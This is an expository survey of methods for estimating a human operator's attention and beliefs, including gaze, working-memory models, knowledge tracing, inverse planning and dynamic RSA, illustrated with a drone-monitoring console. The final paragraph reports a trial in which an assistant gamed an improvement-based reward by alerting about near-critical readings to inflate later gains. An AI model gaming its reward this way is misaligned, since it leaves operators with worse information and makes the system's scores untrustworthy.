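Gopinath and colleagues had outside observers watch the driving video with the viewer's gaze marked on it and judge how aware the viewer was of particular spots. This avoids interrupting the viewer, but the observers were inferring awareness from gaze, so a model trained on their judgements can't learn to recognise someone who looked straight at a hazard and missed it.

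### Looking without noticing, and noticing without looking

Such misses are common enough that accident researchers have a name for them, "looked but failed to see". Kotseruba and Tsotsos describe drivers who look towards an approaching motorcycle at a T-junction and pull out in front of it anyway. In experiments that remove the usual cues of motion and lighting, drivers miss changes to traffic signs even when told to watch for them. A driver's eyes can rest on an object while their mind is busy with a conversation or wandering on a familiar route.

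People can also notice things they aren't looking at, because they can shift attention without moving their eyes. Sharp central vision is only about 2° across, while peripheral vision covers more than 95% of the visual field. Peripheral vision detects movement well, and experienced drivers can keep a car in its lane with it alone, but it is poor at separating objects that are close together. A driver may detect a group of pedestrians at the kerb from the corner of an eye without being able to tell them apart. On the drone console, Ruth might notice an icon start to flash at the edge of her view, but she would have to look at it to read "12%".

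An assistant that treats looking and noticing as the same thing can therefore make two mistakes about drone 3's battery:

| | Ruth has noticed the low battery | Ruth has not noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| She looked at the reading | Correct silence | Missed warning: the assistant stays silent although she needs to be told |
| She did not look at it | Redundant warning: the assistant tells her what she already knows | Correct warning |

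Changing the width of the gaze cone can't reduce both missed and redundant warnings. A wider cone counts more objects as seen, so the assistant gives fewer redundant warnings but omits more that the user needs.

It is better for the assistant to treat a look as evidence of noticing than as proof. If operators notice 80% of the readings they look at and 15% of those they don't, the assistant should record probabilities of 0.8 and 0.15 instead of 1 and 0. It can adjust these for how conspicuous the reading is, since object properties gave the largest gain in the study by Zhu and colleagues. It can also use the user's next action. A driver who glances at a stop sign but doesn't slow down may well not have noticed it.

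There is little evidence about how often these mistakes occur in everyday use. Of the 11 driver-awareness systems that Kotseruba and Tsotsos list, only one had a field test, with four drivers on three routes around a university campus. That system took gaze into account in its collision warnings, and it had a higher rate of valid alarms and a lower rate of false ones than a standard system. On some routes, however, the gaze-aware system failed to warn in about 9% of cases.

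### Modelling working memory on smart glasses

Even a perfect record of Ruth's gaze would not show how much she is holding in mind. In *ProMemAssist*, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this with smart glasses that update a model of the wearer's working memory every second. The model determines when the glasses' assistant speaks.

The glasses have a camera and microphones. Software recognises objects in view and transcribes speech, then adds each object or remark to a store of up to seven items. If a new object or remark closely matches a stored item, the system refreshes that item's timestamp instead of adding a copy. It also groups related items into up to four episodes, such as "setting up a dinner table", and a language model summarises them.

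When the store is full, a new item displaces the one with the lowest score:

score = 0.3 × recency + 0.4 × relevance + 0.3 × importance

Recency falls linearly from 1 to 0 over 30 seconds. Relevance is the item's average similarity to the episode summaries. A language model rates importance from 0 to 1. An item with recency 0.3, relevance 0.4 and importance 0.2 scores 0.31.

The system also estimates *interference*, the disruption that a message causes to similar kinds of memory. For a spoken message, it measures the average dissimilarity between the message and other things the wearer has heard. When someone is laying a table, a reminder about utensils interferes less with the remark "Two guests are coming" than with a question about tomorrow's weather. Some theories of memory predict instead that similar items interfere more. Pu and colleagues argue that this applies to memorising and recalling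 information, which their users were not trying to do.

The timing rule treats a possible message as a new memory item and weighs its value against both costs:

utility = 0.6 × importance + 0.4 × relevance − displacement cost − interference cost

The displacement cost is the score of the item that the message would push out. If the utility is above 0.75, the assistant speaks at once. If it is between 0 and 0.75, the message waits and the system reconsiders it as the wearer's memory changes. Otherwise the system discards it. (The researchers give the value part of the formula a range of 0 to 2, but these weights limit it to 1, so the scale used in the tested system is unclear.)

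Suppose a warning about drone 3's battery has importance and relevance of 0.9, would displace an item with a score of 0.1, and has an interference cost of 0.2. Its utility is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the assistant delays the warning while the battery drains. The rule has no term for urgency. Pu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that urgent messages may have to override the rule.

In a test of the system, 12 research engineers and scientists did four tabletop tasks, such as laying a table and packing for a trip. An experimenter interrupted with relevant and irrelevant remarks to keep them mentally busy. In two of the tasks, the memory model controlled the timing of messages. In the other two, a language model with the same observations both wrote the messages and decided whether to deliver them. It was instructed to avoid low-value interruptions.

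The memory-based system produced 218 messages, of which it delivered 130 immediately, held back 31 and discarded 57. The comparison system delivered 332. Participants responded positively to 32 messages from the memory-based system and 31 from the comparison system, or 25% and 9% of those delivered. The timing rule doesn't account for all of this difference. The memory-based system delivered about 200 fewer messages than the comparison system, but it had already produced 114 fewer before the rule was applied.

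Participants also reported less frustration with the memory-based system (2.32 against 3.14 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.043). This was the only significant difference among ten ratings, and ten independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 40% of the time. Ratings of timing, helpfulness and how interruptive the messages were did not differ significantly.

The study didn't test the memory model's accuracy, because it never compared the model's contents with what participants actually had in mind. The system didn't use eye tracking, so it could count an object as remembered just because the object had appeared on camera. It also sometimes stored information from the experimenter's actions instead of the wearer's. The results support sending messages more selectively, but they don't show that modelling memory is the best way to select them.

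### Training highlights on a simulated gaze

*Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (Klößner, Belo and colleagues, 2026) studies a task very close to Ruth's, in which one person supervises four delivery drones on a dashboard that shows eight readings for each drone. At each step, the assistant chooses which of the 32 readings to highlight instead of speaking. It learns how to choose by *reinforcement learning*, trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Training on real operators would be slow, expensive and possibly unsafe, so the researchers used a simulated operator.

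The simulation tracks the true readings, the values the user believes and the current highlights. At each step, it advances the drones and applies the assistant's highlights. A gaze model then takes an image of the dashboard and gives the probability that the user will look at each reading next. The researchers had tuned this model on people doing this kind of monitoring. The user is more likely to look at highlighted readings. The simulation picks one reading at random according to these probabilities and sets the user's belief about it to the true value. The other beliefs stay the same, so they become less accurate as the drones change.

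At every step, the assistant loses points for each gap between a true reading and the user's belief, with larger penalties for more important readings. An error about whether a rotor is working has a weight of 100, while an error about the distance to the drone's target has a weight of 1. The assistant also loses 500 points per step for each highlight. If the user wrongly believes that a rotor is working, the assistant loses 100 points per step, so a highlight that corrects this immediately raises the score only if the user would otherwise have stayed wrong for more than five steps.

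After 20 million training samples, the assistant often highlighted critical events and large gaps in the user's knowledge. In one example, drone 3 entered dangerous wind just as its failed rotor recovered. The assistant highlighted only the rotor. The simulated user looked at the wind speed and then at the rotor. The assistant then removed the highlight, although the wind was still dangerous, because the user now knew about both. A fixed rule that highlights every critical reading for five seconds would have drawn attention to the wind unnecessarily and might have made the user miss the rotor's recovery.

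These are early results. Klößner and colleagues describe examples without measuring how much better the assistant did than a fixed rule, and they had not yet tested it with people. They also found cases where it didn't highlight something but probably should have. Its behaviour depends heavily on the gaze model. If the model underestimates how strongly highlights attract the eye, the assistant learns that they are rarely worth showing. If the model overestimates this, the assistant may learn to highlight too often and distract the user.

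The simulated user also learns a reading perfectly from a single look and never forgets it. A real operator could look at the rotor icon while thinking about the wind and miss the change, but the assistant would already have removed the highlight.

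## Inferring what the user knows from actions and replies

A glance at drone 3's battery leaves the assistant unsure whether Ruth took the number in, but what she does next gives it more to go on. If she knows that the battery is failing, she will probably act on it. The assistant can therefore reason backwards from her action to her belief, which researchers call *inverse planning*. The rule is Bayes' rule with an action as the clue:

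p(belief | action) ∝ p(action | belief) × p(belief)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose the operator's job is to click on any reading that becomes critical. Before seeing what Ruth does, the assistant gives equal odds to her knowing and not knowing about the battery. An operator who knows clicks in time with probability 0.8, and one who doesn't know clicks with probability 0.1, perhaps during a routine check. (These numbers are invented, like those in the other drone examples below.)

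- **She clicks:** 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for "knows" and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for "doesn't know", so "knows" rises to 0.89.
- **She doesn't click:** 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for "knows" and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for "doesn't know", so "knows" falls to 0.18.

Doing nothing is therefore evidence too, as long as the assistant can say how often an informed operator would have done something.

A click is evidence only about the moment when it happens. In a study with human operators, Das and colleagues recorded clicks during each scene and asked participants afterwards which readings had become critical. The clicks and the answers often disagreed, partly because the answers also depended on memory. An assistant that sees Ruth click should not assume she still has the battery in mind a minute later.

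### Ignorant, busy or indifferent

The calculation above assumes that an informed operator is free to click. Suppose instead that the 0.5 for "knows" consists of 0.35 for "knows and is free" and 0.15 for "knows but is busy", and that busy operators click with probability only 0.1. The same missing click now gives a different answer:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of no click | Product | Posterior |
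|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows, free | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.070 | 0.11 |
| Knows, busy | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 | 0.21 |
| Doesn't know | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.450 | 0.69 |

The probability that Ruth knows is now 0.31 instead of 0.18, and if she does know, she is more likely to be busy than free.

The assistant can estimate what she knows more accurately if it has evidence about her attention. If the microphone shows that she is on a radio call, a missing click has probability 0.9 whether or not she knows, so the estimate should stay at 0.5. If she is clearly free, the estimate should fall to 0.18. The assistant therefore has to estimate her attention at the same time as it interprets the missing click.

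The error grows if the assistant counts repeated inaction as independent evidence. After two steps without a click, the simple model gives a probability of 0.05 that the operator knows. The probability is 0.25 in a model where a busy operator stays busy for both steps.

Ruth might also know about the battery and be free to act, but decide not to, perhaps because drone 3 is about to land anyway. If 0.10 of the prior goes to this indifference, taken from the 0.35 for "knows and is free", and indifferent operators also click with probability 0.1, then the probability of "knows" ends at 0.38. Indifference looks the same as ignorance to the assistant, so if its model leaves indifference out, it will keep telling Ruth about a battery she has already decided not to act on.

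Gao, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, faced this problem with a robot that cooks alongside a person. When the person does something unexpected, they may have a different goal, have chosen the wrong action for the right goal, or not know what an action requires or causes. The researchers judged these causes too ambiguous to tell apart, so their robot gives a layered explanation that includes the goal and the action it expects from both itself and the person. If the person still does something different, such as fetching the lettuce before the plate, the robot changes its own plan to fit.

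That is a reasonable solution in a kitchen, where there is time to explain everything. On the drone console, a layered explanation could take up the voice channel for most of a scene, so trying to separate the causes is worthwhile. A busy operator may need only a beep when her call ends, one who doesn't know needs the full message, and an indifferent one needs nothing.

All these calculations depend on the likelihoods, such as the 0.8 and the 0.1. A designer can get them from a planner, past response rates, a model of how listeners give feedback, or a language model.

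### Predicting actions with a planner

A planner can work out what a sensible person would do under each possible belief. Buehler and Weisswange (2020), in *Theory of Mind based Communication for Human Agent Cooperation*, use this approach for an assistant that watches someone move through a grid. They assume that people usually, but not always, choose the action that looks best to them:

p(action | belief) ∝ exp(τ × Q(belief, action))

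*Q* is the total future reward that a person with this belief would expect from the action, and *τ* describes how reliably the person picks the best action. Suppose checking drone 3 is worth 2 points more than carrying on to an operator who thinks its battery is failing, and 2 points less to one who thinks it is fine. With *τ* = 1, the first operator checks with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.12. If Ruth carries on, the probability that she knows the battery is failing falls from 0.5 to 0.12. With *τ* = 0.5 it falls only to 0.27, because a more erratic operator might carry on even if she knew.

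In one of Buehler and Weisswange's scenarios, a simulated person is heading for one of two possible goals. A door on the shorter route is closed, but the person believes it is open. At first, the assistant does not know what the person believes about the door or the goal. When the person turns towards the blocked route, the assistant infers that they probably have the right goal but wrongly believe the door is open, so it tells them the door is closed. A system that only checked whether someone had left the best route would detect a problem but could not tell which belief was wrong.

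The assistant also needs to represent how unsure it is about the person's own uncertainty. Buehler and Weisswange use a *Dirichlet distribution*, which has one positive number for each possible value of a fact. The relative sizes of the numbers give the person's expected belief, and their total reflects how sure the assistant is about that belief. For the door, (1, 1) would mean the person could believe almost anything, while (10, 10) would mean the person is probably undecided. After each action, the assistant draws 100 possible beliefs, takes account of how well each one predicts the action, and fits a new Dirichlet distribution.

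The simulated person chose actions with the same kind of planner that the assistant used to interpret them. The assistant could also see everything the person saw. The scenarios show that the reasoning works in the easy case, where the assistant's model of the person is right.

GOMA, the household assistant that tracks its partner with particles, makes less use of actions. In the algorithm that Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, describe, each step goes as follows:

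1. The robot updates its own beliefs about the home from what it sees and what the person tells it.
2. It updates its estimate of the person's goal. It multiplies the probability of each goal by how likely the person's last action and message would be if they had that goal.
3. For each particle, which is one possible version of the person's beliefs, it draws a possible state of the home from its own beliefs.
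4. It simulates what the person would observe in that state.
5. It updates the particle with this simulated observation and with whatever the robot last told the person.

The robot then compares the plans that the person would make with and without a piece of information to decide whether to share it.

The algorithm uses behaviour only in step 2, to infer the person's goal. It updates the particles according to what the person has probably seen and heard, regardless of what they do next. If someone who needs plates opens the fridge, that suggests they think the plates might be in there, but the algorithm gives no extra weight to particles in which they believe this. If a drone assistant used the same method and told Karl about a battery, every particle would show that he knew about it, even after he had done nothing for a minute.

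Adding the missing step should take fairly little extra computation, because GOMA already runs a planner on each particle to predict the person's next action. It could multiply each particle's weight by the probability that the particle's plan gave to the action the person took.

Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) also start from what the person can see. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, they use a robot's own observations to estimate a teammate's beliefs about a changing home, and they have extended the method from simulation to a real robot.

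### Guess and slip rates

A planner needs a detailed description of the task and of what the person wants. Tutoring software often uses two error rates instead, in a method called *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in 1994 to estimate whether a student has mastered a skill. One rate is how often students who have mastered the skill slip and answer wrongly, and the other is how often students who have not mastered it guess correctly (*Knowledge Tracing*, 2022).

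Write *L* for the current probability that the student has mastered the skill, *S* for the slip rate, *G* for the guess rate and *T* for the probability of learning the skill between one question and the next. *Deep Knowledge Tracing and Dynamic Student Classification for Knowledge Tracing* (2018) gives the update in three parts:

- After a correct answer: L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]
- After a wrong answer: L′ = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]
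- Before the next question: L″ = L′ + (1 − L′)T

The first drone calculation uses the same method, with a slip rate of 0.2 and a guess rate of 0.1. A missing click counts as a wrong answer, so L falls from 0.5 to 0.18. If an operator who hasn't noticed the battery has a 20% chance of noticing it before the next step, L then rises to 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.2 ≈ 0.35.

The standard model assumes that students never forget a skill, which may be tolerable for fractions but is a poor assumption for battery readings. *StanBKT* (2026) includes a forgetting rate *F*, which changes the last formula to L″ = L′(1 − F) + (1 − L′)T. With a 10% chance of forgetting per step, the 0.35 becomes 0.33. The drop would be much larger for an operator who had recently clicked, because L would be high, leaving more to forget.

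Knowledge tracing is attractive mainly because a designer can learn the rates from records. The software library *pyBKT* (2021) fits them to logs of past answers with *expectation maximization*, which alternates between estimating what each student knew and adjusting the rates to match. A drone assistant could do the same with logs of faults and clicks.

However, a fitted slip rate combines every reason why an informed person might fail to respond. In the example with busy operators, those who know fail to click 41% of the time on average. A slip rate of 0.41 gives the correct overall estimate of 0.31 after a missing click. But the assistant would use 0.31 in every case, when the correct estimate is 0.5 if Ruth is on the radio and 0.18 if she is free. It would interrupt her calls too readily and wait too long when she was free. Separate slip rates for each attention state would fix this,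 if there were enough data to fit them.

A low click rate in the logs is also ambiguous, because operators may seldom know about faults, or may know about them but seldom click. Asking some operators what they know, as Das and colleagues did before and after each scene, would help to distinguish these cases.

### Feedback, and when to ask for it

People also give evidence by nodding, saying "uh-huh", frowning or looking at whatever the speaker mentioned. These signals are richer than a click because they can reveal where communication broke down. Buschmeier and Kopp (2014), in *When to Elicit Feedback in Dialogue*, model a listener with five variables:

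- **Contact:** is the listener engaged with the speaker?
- **Perception:** can the listener hear the message?
- **Understanding:** does the listener grasp what it means?
- **Acceptance:** does the listener accept the message?
- **Agreement:** does the listener agree with it?

Each variable can be low, medium or high, and a Bayesian network connects the variables to each other, to the listener's signals and to the context. If Ruth asks "Which drone?" after hearing "Battery", she has perceived the message but not understood it, so the assistant should name the drone. If she says "What?", it should repeat the message.

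An earlier version of the model treated each part of an utterance separately. When the listener gave no signal, it could only keep its last estimate indefinitely or return immediately to a default. Buschmeier and Kopp's dynamic version uses each estimate as the prior for the next, so confidence fades gradually. In one simulation, the listener gives no feedback and looks away, and the model soon lowers its estimate of the listener's perception from medium to low. In another, the listener signals understanding, and the estimate stays favourable through a later step with no feedback.

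That second simulation also shows that a signal of one state can be evidence against another. While the listener signals only understanding, estimated acceptance remains low, because someone who accepted the message would usually show it. Once the listener signals acceptance, the estimates of perception and understanding also change.

If the listener gives too little feedback, the assistant can ask for some. Buschmeier and Kopp suggest doing this when the assistant is very uncertain about the listener, when its estimate has stopped changing, or when the estimate is far from the state it wants the listener to be in. To measure that distance they use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

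D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × ln[P(i) / Q(i)]

*P* is the current estimate for low, medium and high, and *Q* is the desired state, set at 0.01, 0.30 and 0.69. In the example, the assistant asks when the divergence is above 1.0 and has fallen by less than 0.1 since the last step. The simulated listener signals understanding early on and then goes quiet, and the assistant asks at step 6, when the divergence is 1.03 and has changed by 0.077.

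An assistant with no idea whether the user's understanding is low, medium or high gives each a probability of one third. This produces a divergence of about 0.96, which is below the threshold, so the assistant would not ask, even though complete uncertainty is one of the reasons for asking. A designer could lower the threshold or test for uncertainty separately. Buschmeier and Kopp present the model as a first step and report only simulated examples, so its numbers are best read as illustrations.

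A question is most useful to the drone assistant when the possible answers would lead it to send different messages. If Ruth hasn't clicked and the assistant can't tell whether she is busy or unaware, asking "Seen drone 3?" might tell it which, but the question already names the drone, so the assistant could almost have given the warning instead.

### Language models as predictors of behaviour

Planners, response logs and hand-built networks all take work to prepare for a new task. A language model can predict what people would do in situations nobody has modelled, so some recent systems use one to estimate the likelihood and still update with Bayes' rule.

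Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, tested this on a building game. A person and a robot assemble coloured pieces into one structure, but each sees only a flat picture of the finished structure from their own side. The robot has to infer the person's picture. For each candidate picture, a language model lists the moves that a person with that picture might make. The system then measures how well these predictions fit the person's moves so far and uses the result as that picture's likelihood.

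Five graduate students played with three versions of the robot. They needed 5.2 steps on average with the full system and 6.4 with a version that had the same planner and conversation software but no estimate of the person's goal. With so few participants, this gap is only suggestive. The third version, trained by reinforcement learning, did much worse, and four of the five participants gave up on it. The full system initially gave each of four candidate pictures a probability of 0.25, and the average probability of the correct one rose after each of two updates.

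The likelihoods also need caution, because a language model's rating of how well a move fits a prediction may not be a calibrated probability. Moves rated at 0.8 might not happen 80% of the time. If the ratings are too extreme, the assistant becomes certain too quickly. Mangalindan and colleagues list calibrated uncertainty as future work. Their system infers a goal that stays fixed throughout the game, whereas Ruth's beliefs change as the drones move. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) addresses changing beliefs, and uses a language model to help infer them from a person's observations and actions together.

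The likelihood of an action also depends on what else the person could have done. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) gives the example of two people sharing a burrito at a food truck, where an observer's conclusions depend on what other options the pair seemed to have. A language model in that work proposes a short list of alternatives and describes their features, and an explicit model does the inference. Similarly, Ruth's failure to click on drone 3 is weak evidence about what she knows if a more urgent fault on drone 4 needed her attention in the same few seconds.

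Testing every hypothesis in this way can be too slow for live use. *MindZero* moves the work into training. A planner or a second language model estimates how likely the user's actions would be under each hypothesis that the trained model proposes. If *q* is the probability that the trained model gives to a hypothesis, its reward is:

reward = Σ q × ln[p(actions | hypothesis) × p(hypothesis)] − Σ q × ln q

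The last term rewards the model for spreading its probability over several hypotheses. The sum of the terms is highest when the probabilities match those given by Bayes' rule. In the first drone example, the products after a missing click were 0.10 for "knows" and 0.45 for the alternative. A model that assigns "knows" a probability of 0.18 earns a reward of −0.60, compared with −0.86 for a probability of 0.5 and −0.80 for a probability of 0.

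Training requires no labels of what users were thinking, and the trained model produces its estimates in a single pass. In the *MindZero* experiments, language models alone were not accurate enough, and explicit inference improved accuracy but was slow and compute-intensive. The trained model outperformed both. However, it still inherits errors from the evaluator that supplied the likelihoods. If that evaluator assumes that informed operators always click, the trained model will learn to treat operators who are too busy to click as uninformed.

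### Learning how one person updates

The methods so far estimate what someone believes at a given moment. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, estimate something more lasting, namely how a particular person turns observations into beliefs. Their method is called *assistive state estimation*, and it learns from past actions:

1. The person performs a task, and the system records what they observed and did.
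2. The person says what they were trying to achieve.
3. The system computes how someone who knew the true situation would act to achieve it.
4. It considers many possible ways of updating beliefs. For each one, it works out what the person would have believed at every moment and how likely their actions would then have been.
5. It keeps the way of updating that makes the recorded actions most likely.

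The predicted probability of an action *a* is the sum over situations *s* of π(a | s) × *b*θ(*s*). Here π is the near-optimal behaviour from step 3, *θ* describes a way of updating, and *b*θ(*s*) is the resulting belief that the situation is *s*.

Suppose the assistant is estimating *θ*, the probability that Karl works out what a beep refers to. If he clicks with probability 0.8 when he has worked it out and 0.1 when he hasn't, the expected fraction of beeps followed by a click is 0.8*θ* + 0.1(1 − *θ*). If he clicked after 9 of the last 20 beeps, or 45%, the best-fitting value of *θ* is 0.5. The assistant can use this estimate the next time it considers beeping.

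Once the system has a model of the person, it chooses what to show them so that their beliefs end up as close as possible to its own. This can mean showing something other than the plain reading, which raises questions of honesty as well as accuracy.

Twelve people tried the system on four tasks. In two of them, the researchers imposed a limitation on the participants and told the system what it was. When participants had to recognise handwritten digits from one row of pixels at a time, accuracy was 74.2% when the system chose which row to reveal next and 71.7% when the rows came in random order. In a driving game with a delayed picture, participants drove much better when the system showed them its prediction of the current view instead.

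The other two tasks are more relevant here because the system had to learn how the person updates their beliefs. In a navigation task, participants worked out their position from descriptions of nearby objects, but their map left out some of the objects. The system learned that describing the missing objects didn't help, so it described others. Participants reached their goals faster than without help, and did better than with a version of the system that didn't learn.

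Players of a spacecraft-landing game tended to land at an unsafe angle, although nobody had built in a limitation. The system inferred that they underestimated small tilts, so it exaggerated the tilt indicator by a different amount for each player, and the average tilt fell.

The navigation result is the best evidence that learning a personal model helps, because it includes a comparison without learning. In the landing game, an exaggerated indicator might help anyone because it is easier to see. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they never measured participants' beliefs, so they can't say whether better beliefs caused the better performance. In a simulation where they could measure beliefs, the typical probability that a simulated user gave to the true situation rose from about 0.18 to 0.49, but the system already had an accurate model of how that user updated its beliefs.

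The method also attributes mistakes to wrong beliefs. If Karl knows about the wind but is slow with the mouse, the system may conclude that he didn't understand the message. A drone assistant would at least avoid the awkward second step, because the operator's task is the same every day.

### What the drone planner leaves out

The d-RSA planner published by Das and colleagues doesn't infer what the user knows from their actions or replies. It starts from an assumed set of user beliefs, predicts how each possible sequence of messages would change them, and chooses the best sequence for the next seven time steps. It then sends those messages one after another. A click, a question or a long silence from the operator doesn't change its estimate of those beliefs or its plan. Das and colleagues suggest adding behavioural monitoring, such as eye tracking, later, but their study with human operators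 used the planner unchanged.

The prediction and the correction would be easy to combine, because the predicted belief can serve as the prior for the next observation. Suppose the planner predicts that after "Wind speed" there is a 0.8 probability that Ruth knows about drone 2. She is free, but a step passes and she doesn't click. With the click rates used above, the estimate falls to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.18) ≈ 0.47, and it is probably worth naming the drone. The published planner would keep its estimate at 0.8 and move on to the battery. The drawback of the correction is that the assistant has to plan again after each response, while the drones keep flying.

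## Predicting what a message will do to the user's attention and beliefs

Before the assistant says "Wind speed" to Ruth, it needs to predict what she will believe after hearing it. The drone planner built by Das and colleagues makes this prediction with dynamic RSA (d-RSA). The model calculates which readings the message could refer to, how this user will interpret it, where her attention will go and what she will then believe. Each step is a short equation, so the assistant can simulate Ruth's response to every available message before it speaks.

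### How standard RSA models a listener

Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, describe the standard model as three layers. At the bottom is a literal listener, who takes a message at face value. Above this is a speaker, who chooses a message by predicting how the literal listener will interpret it:

S(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L(s | u) − C(u)])

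Here *s* is what the speaker wants to convey, *u* is the message, *L*(*s* | *u*) is the probability that the literal listener gives to *s* after hearing *u*, and *C*(*u*) is the penalty for using the message, such as its length. The number *α* describes how reliably the speaker picks the best message. The top level is a pragmatic listener, who uses Bayes' rule to infer from the message what this speaker probably meant.

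Suppose a speaker can use one word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. A literal listener who hears "blue" gives each blue object a probability of 0.5. A pragmatic listener also reasons that a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle", which fits only that object, while no single word identifies the blue square. With *α* = 1 and equal costs, the pragmatic listener gives the blue square 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4. If the listener already considered the circle more than one and a half times as likely as the blue square, the circle is still the better guess.

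This model handles one message about a situation that stays the same, from a speaker who already knows what to convey. The drone assistant also has to choose which problem to mention while the drones keep changing.

### From a message to an interpretation

d-RSA begins with a *lexicon*, a table of which messages fit which properties. The entry *M*(*u*, *p*) is 1 if message *u* could refer to property *p*, and 0 otherwise. "Drone 2 wind speed is high" fits one property, "Wind speed" fits four, and a beep fits all 24.

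The bottom layer is a literal speaker instead of a literal listener. This imaginary speaker picks at random among the messages that fit a property:

S₀(u | p) = M(u, p) / (number of messages that fit p)

If a full message, the words "Wind speed" and a beep all fit the wind reading at drone 2, the literal speaker uses each with probability 1/3.

The listener combines this with a prior, *P*(*p*), which is the probability that the assistant is talking about property *p* before any message arrives:

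L₁(p | u) = S₀(u | p) × P(p) / Σ [S₀(u | p′) × P(p′)]

The sum runs over every property *p′*. The basic version of d-RSA gives all 24 properties the same prior. The full version uses a prior that depends on what this user believes and on which values count as critical. The examples here use a simple prior of this kind, with *P*(*p*) proportional to the user's probability that *p* is critical.

To keep the numbers small, treat the wind at each drone as either dangerous or safe, and suppose that both operators know the air is calm at drones 1 and 4. Ruth gives probability 0.7 to dangerous wind at drone 2 and about 0.08 to dangerous wind at drone 3, so she expects trouble at drone 2 by nine to one. When she hears "Wind speed", the calculation is:

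- **Drone 2:** 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.300
- **Drone 3:** 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.033
- **Probability that she takes it to mean drone 2:** 0.300 / 0.333 = 0.9

The 1/3 cancels, so the interpretation depends only on her expectations. Karl assigns a probability of 0.1 to dangerous wind at each of the two drones, so he assigns a probability of 0.5 to the message being about drone 2.

Because the imaginary speaker chooses at random, this listener never reasons that the speaker would have used a better word if it had meant something else. In the example with the coloured shapes, the d-RSA listener would still assign a probability of 0.5 to each blue object. This makes little difference here because every drone has its own full message, and the absence of that message is equally strong evidence against drone 2 and drone 3.

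### From interpretation to belief

The next step turns the interpretation into attention. Das and colleagues set the two equal:

attention(p) = L₁(p | u)

Ruth therefore directs 0.9 of her attention to the wind at drone 2 and 0.1 to the wind at drone 3. The final equation updates the probability she gives to the true value of each reading:

new belief = attention × 1 + (1 − attention) × old belief

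The 1 is the user's belief in the true value after attending to a reading, because the model assumes that a user who attends to a reading learns its true value. For a false value, the 1 is replaced with 0. If the user doesn't attend to the reading, their belief stays the same.

The shorter message raises Ruth's belief that the wind at drone 2 is dangerous from 0.7 to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97. It raises Karl's from 0.1 to only 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The full message puts all of their attention on drone 2 and raises both beliefs to 1. Naming the drone adds a further 0.03 to Ruth's belief and 0.45 to Karl's but takes one more time step, so the right wording depends on the user.

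Basic d-RSA would miss the difference in how users interpret the message. With a uniform prior, it predicts that "Wind speed" will send a quarter of any user's attention to each drone. Its predicted belief for Ruth would be 0.78, so the assistant would probably use the extra step to name a drone she already had in mind.

The new beliefs also shape how the user interprets the next message. Suppose the assistant repeats "Wind speed" to Karl. In the model, after the first message, his belief in danger is 0.55 for drone 2 and has halved to 0.05 for drone 3, where the air is calm. He now considers danger eleven times as likely at drone 2 as at drone 3, so the second "Wind speed" raises his belief in danger at drone 2 to 0.96. Naming the drone at the start would still have been better, because it takes three steps instead of four.

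Karl's 0.55 averages two possible outcomes. Either he looks at drone 2 and knows about the wind, or he looks at drone 3 and still gives drone 2 a probability of about 0.1. Like any single table of probabilities, the model can't represent these outcomes separately, which can mislead the assistant about how he will interpret the next message.

### Beeps and silence

The same equations apply to a beep. Since a beep fits every property, the user's expectations alone determine where it directs attention. Suppose Ruth also gives a probability of 0.01 to trouble at each of the 20 readings other than wind. A beep then sends 0.7 / 0.98 ≈ 0.71 of her attention to the wind at drone 2. If Karl considers trouble equally likely at all 22 readings that remain possible, only 1/22 of his attention goes there.

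Silence is also a message in d-RSA. It gives every property the same small amount of attention, which represents the user scanning the display or letting their mind wander. With an invented value of 0.01 per property, Karl's belief about drone 2 would rise from 0.10 to 0.11 after one silent step and to about 0.16 after seven.

| Message | Ruth's belief about drone 2 (0.70 before) | Karl's belief about drone 2 (0.10 before) |
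|---|---|---|
| Full message | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Wind speed" | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Beep | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| Silence | 0.70 | 0.11 |

In d-RSA, the user can notice things unaided while the assistant is silent, but not during the later steps of a long message, when they are still listening. In those steps, the model sets the user's attention to every property to zero, so their beliefs don't change. A long message also delays the next one.

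### Scoring the result

To compare messages, the assistant needs to turn the predicted beliefs into a single score. The reward at each time step is the sum, over all properties that are critical at that moment, of the probability that the user gives to the true value:

reward = Σ belief in the true value of p × Cr(p)

*Cr*(*p*) is 1 if *p* is critical now and 0 otherwise. Suppose drone 3's battery is also critical, and both operators give its true value a probability of 0.1. After the message "Wind speed", the reward is 0.97 + 0.1 = 1.07 for Ruth and 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.65 for Karl, out of a possible 2.

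The reward determines both which problem the assistant mentions and how it words the message, whether the assistant looks one step ahead or several. Standard RSA does not determine which problem to mention.

Das and colleagues dropped the cost term from the reward because rewards vary so much between scenes that they couldn't find a reliable scale for costs. The planner instead accounts for the time each message takes. The reward also treats all critical properties as equally important, so a slowly draining battery counts as much as a failed rotor. Das and colleagues suggest adding levels of urgency in later work.

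They tried two other rewards. One scored how much the user's beliefs improved instead of how accurate they were. In 12 initial trials, the assistant exploited this by sending alerts about readings close to critical, to produce a larger improvement later.

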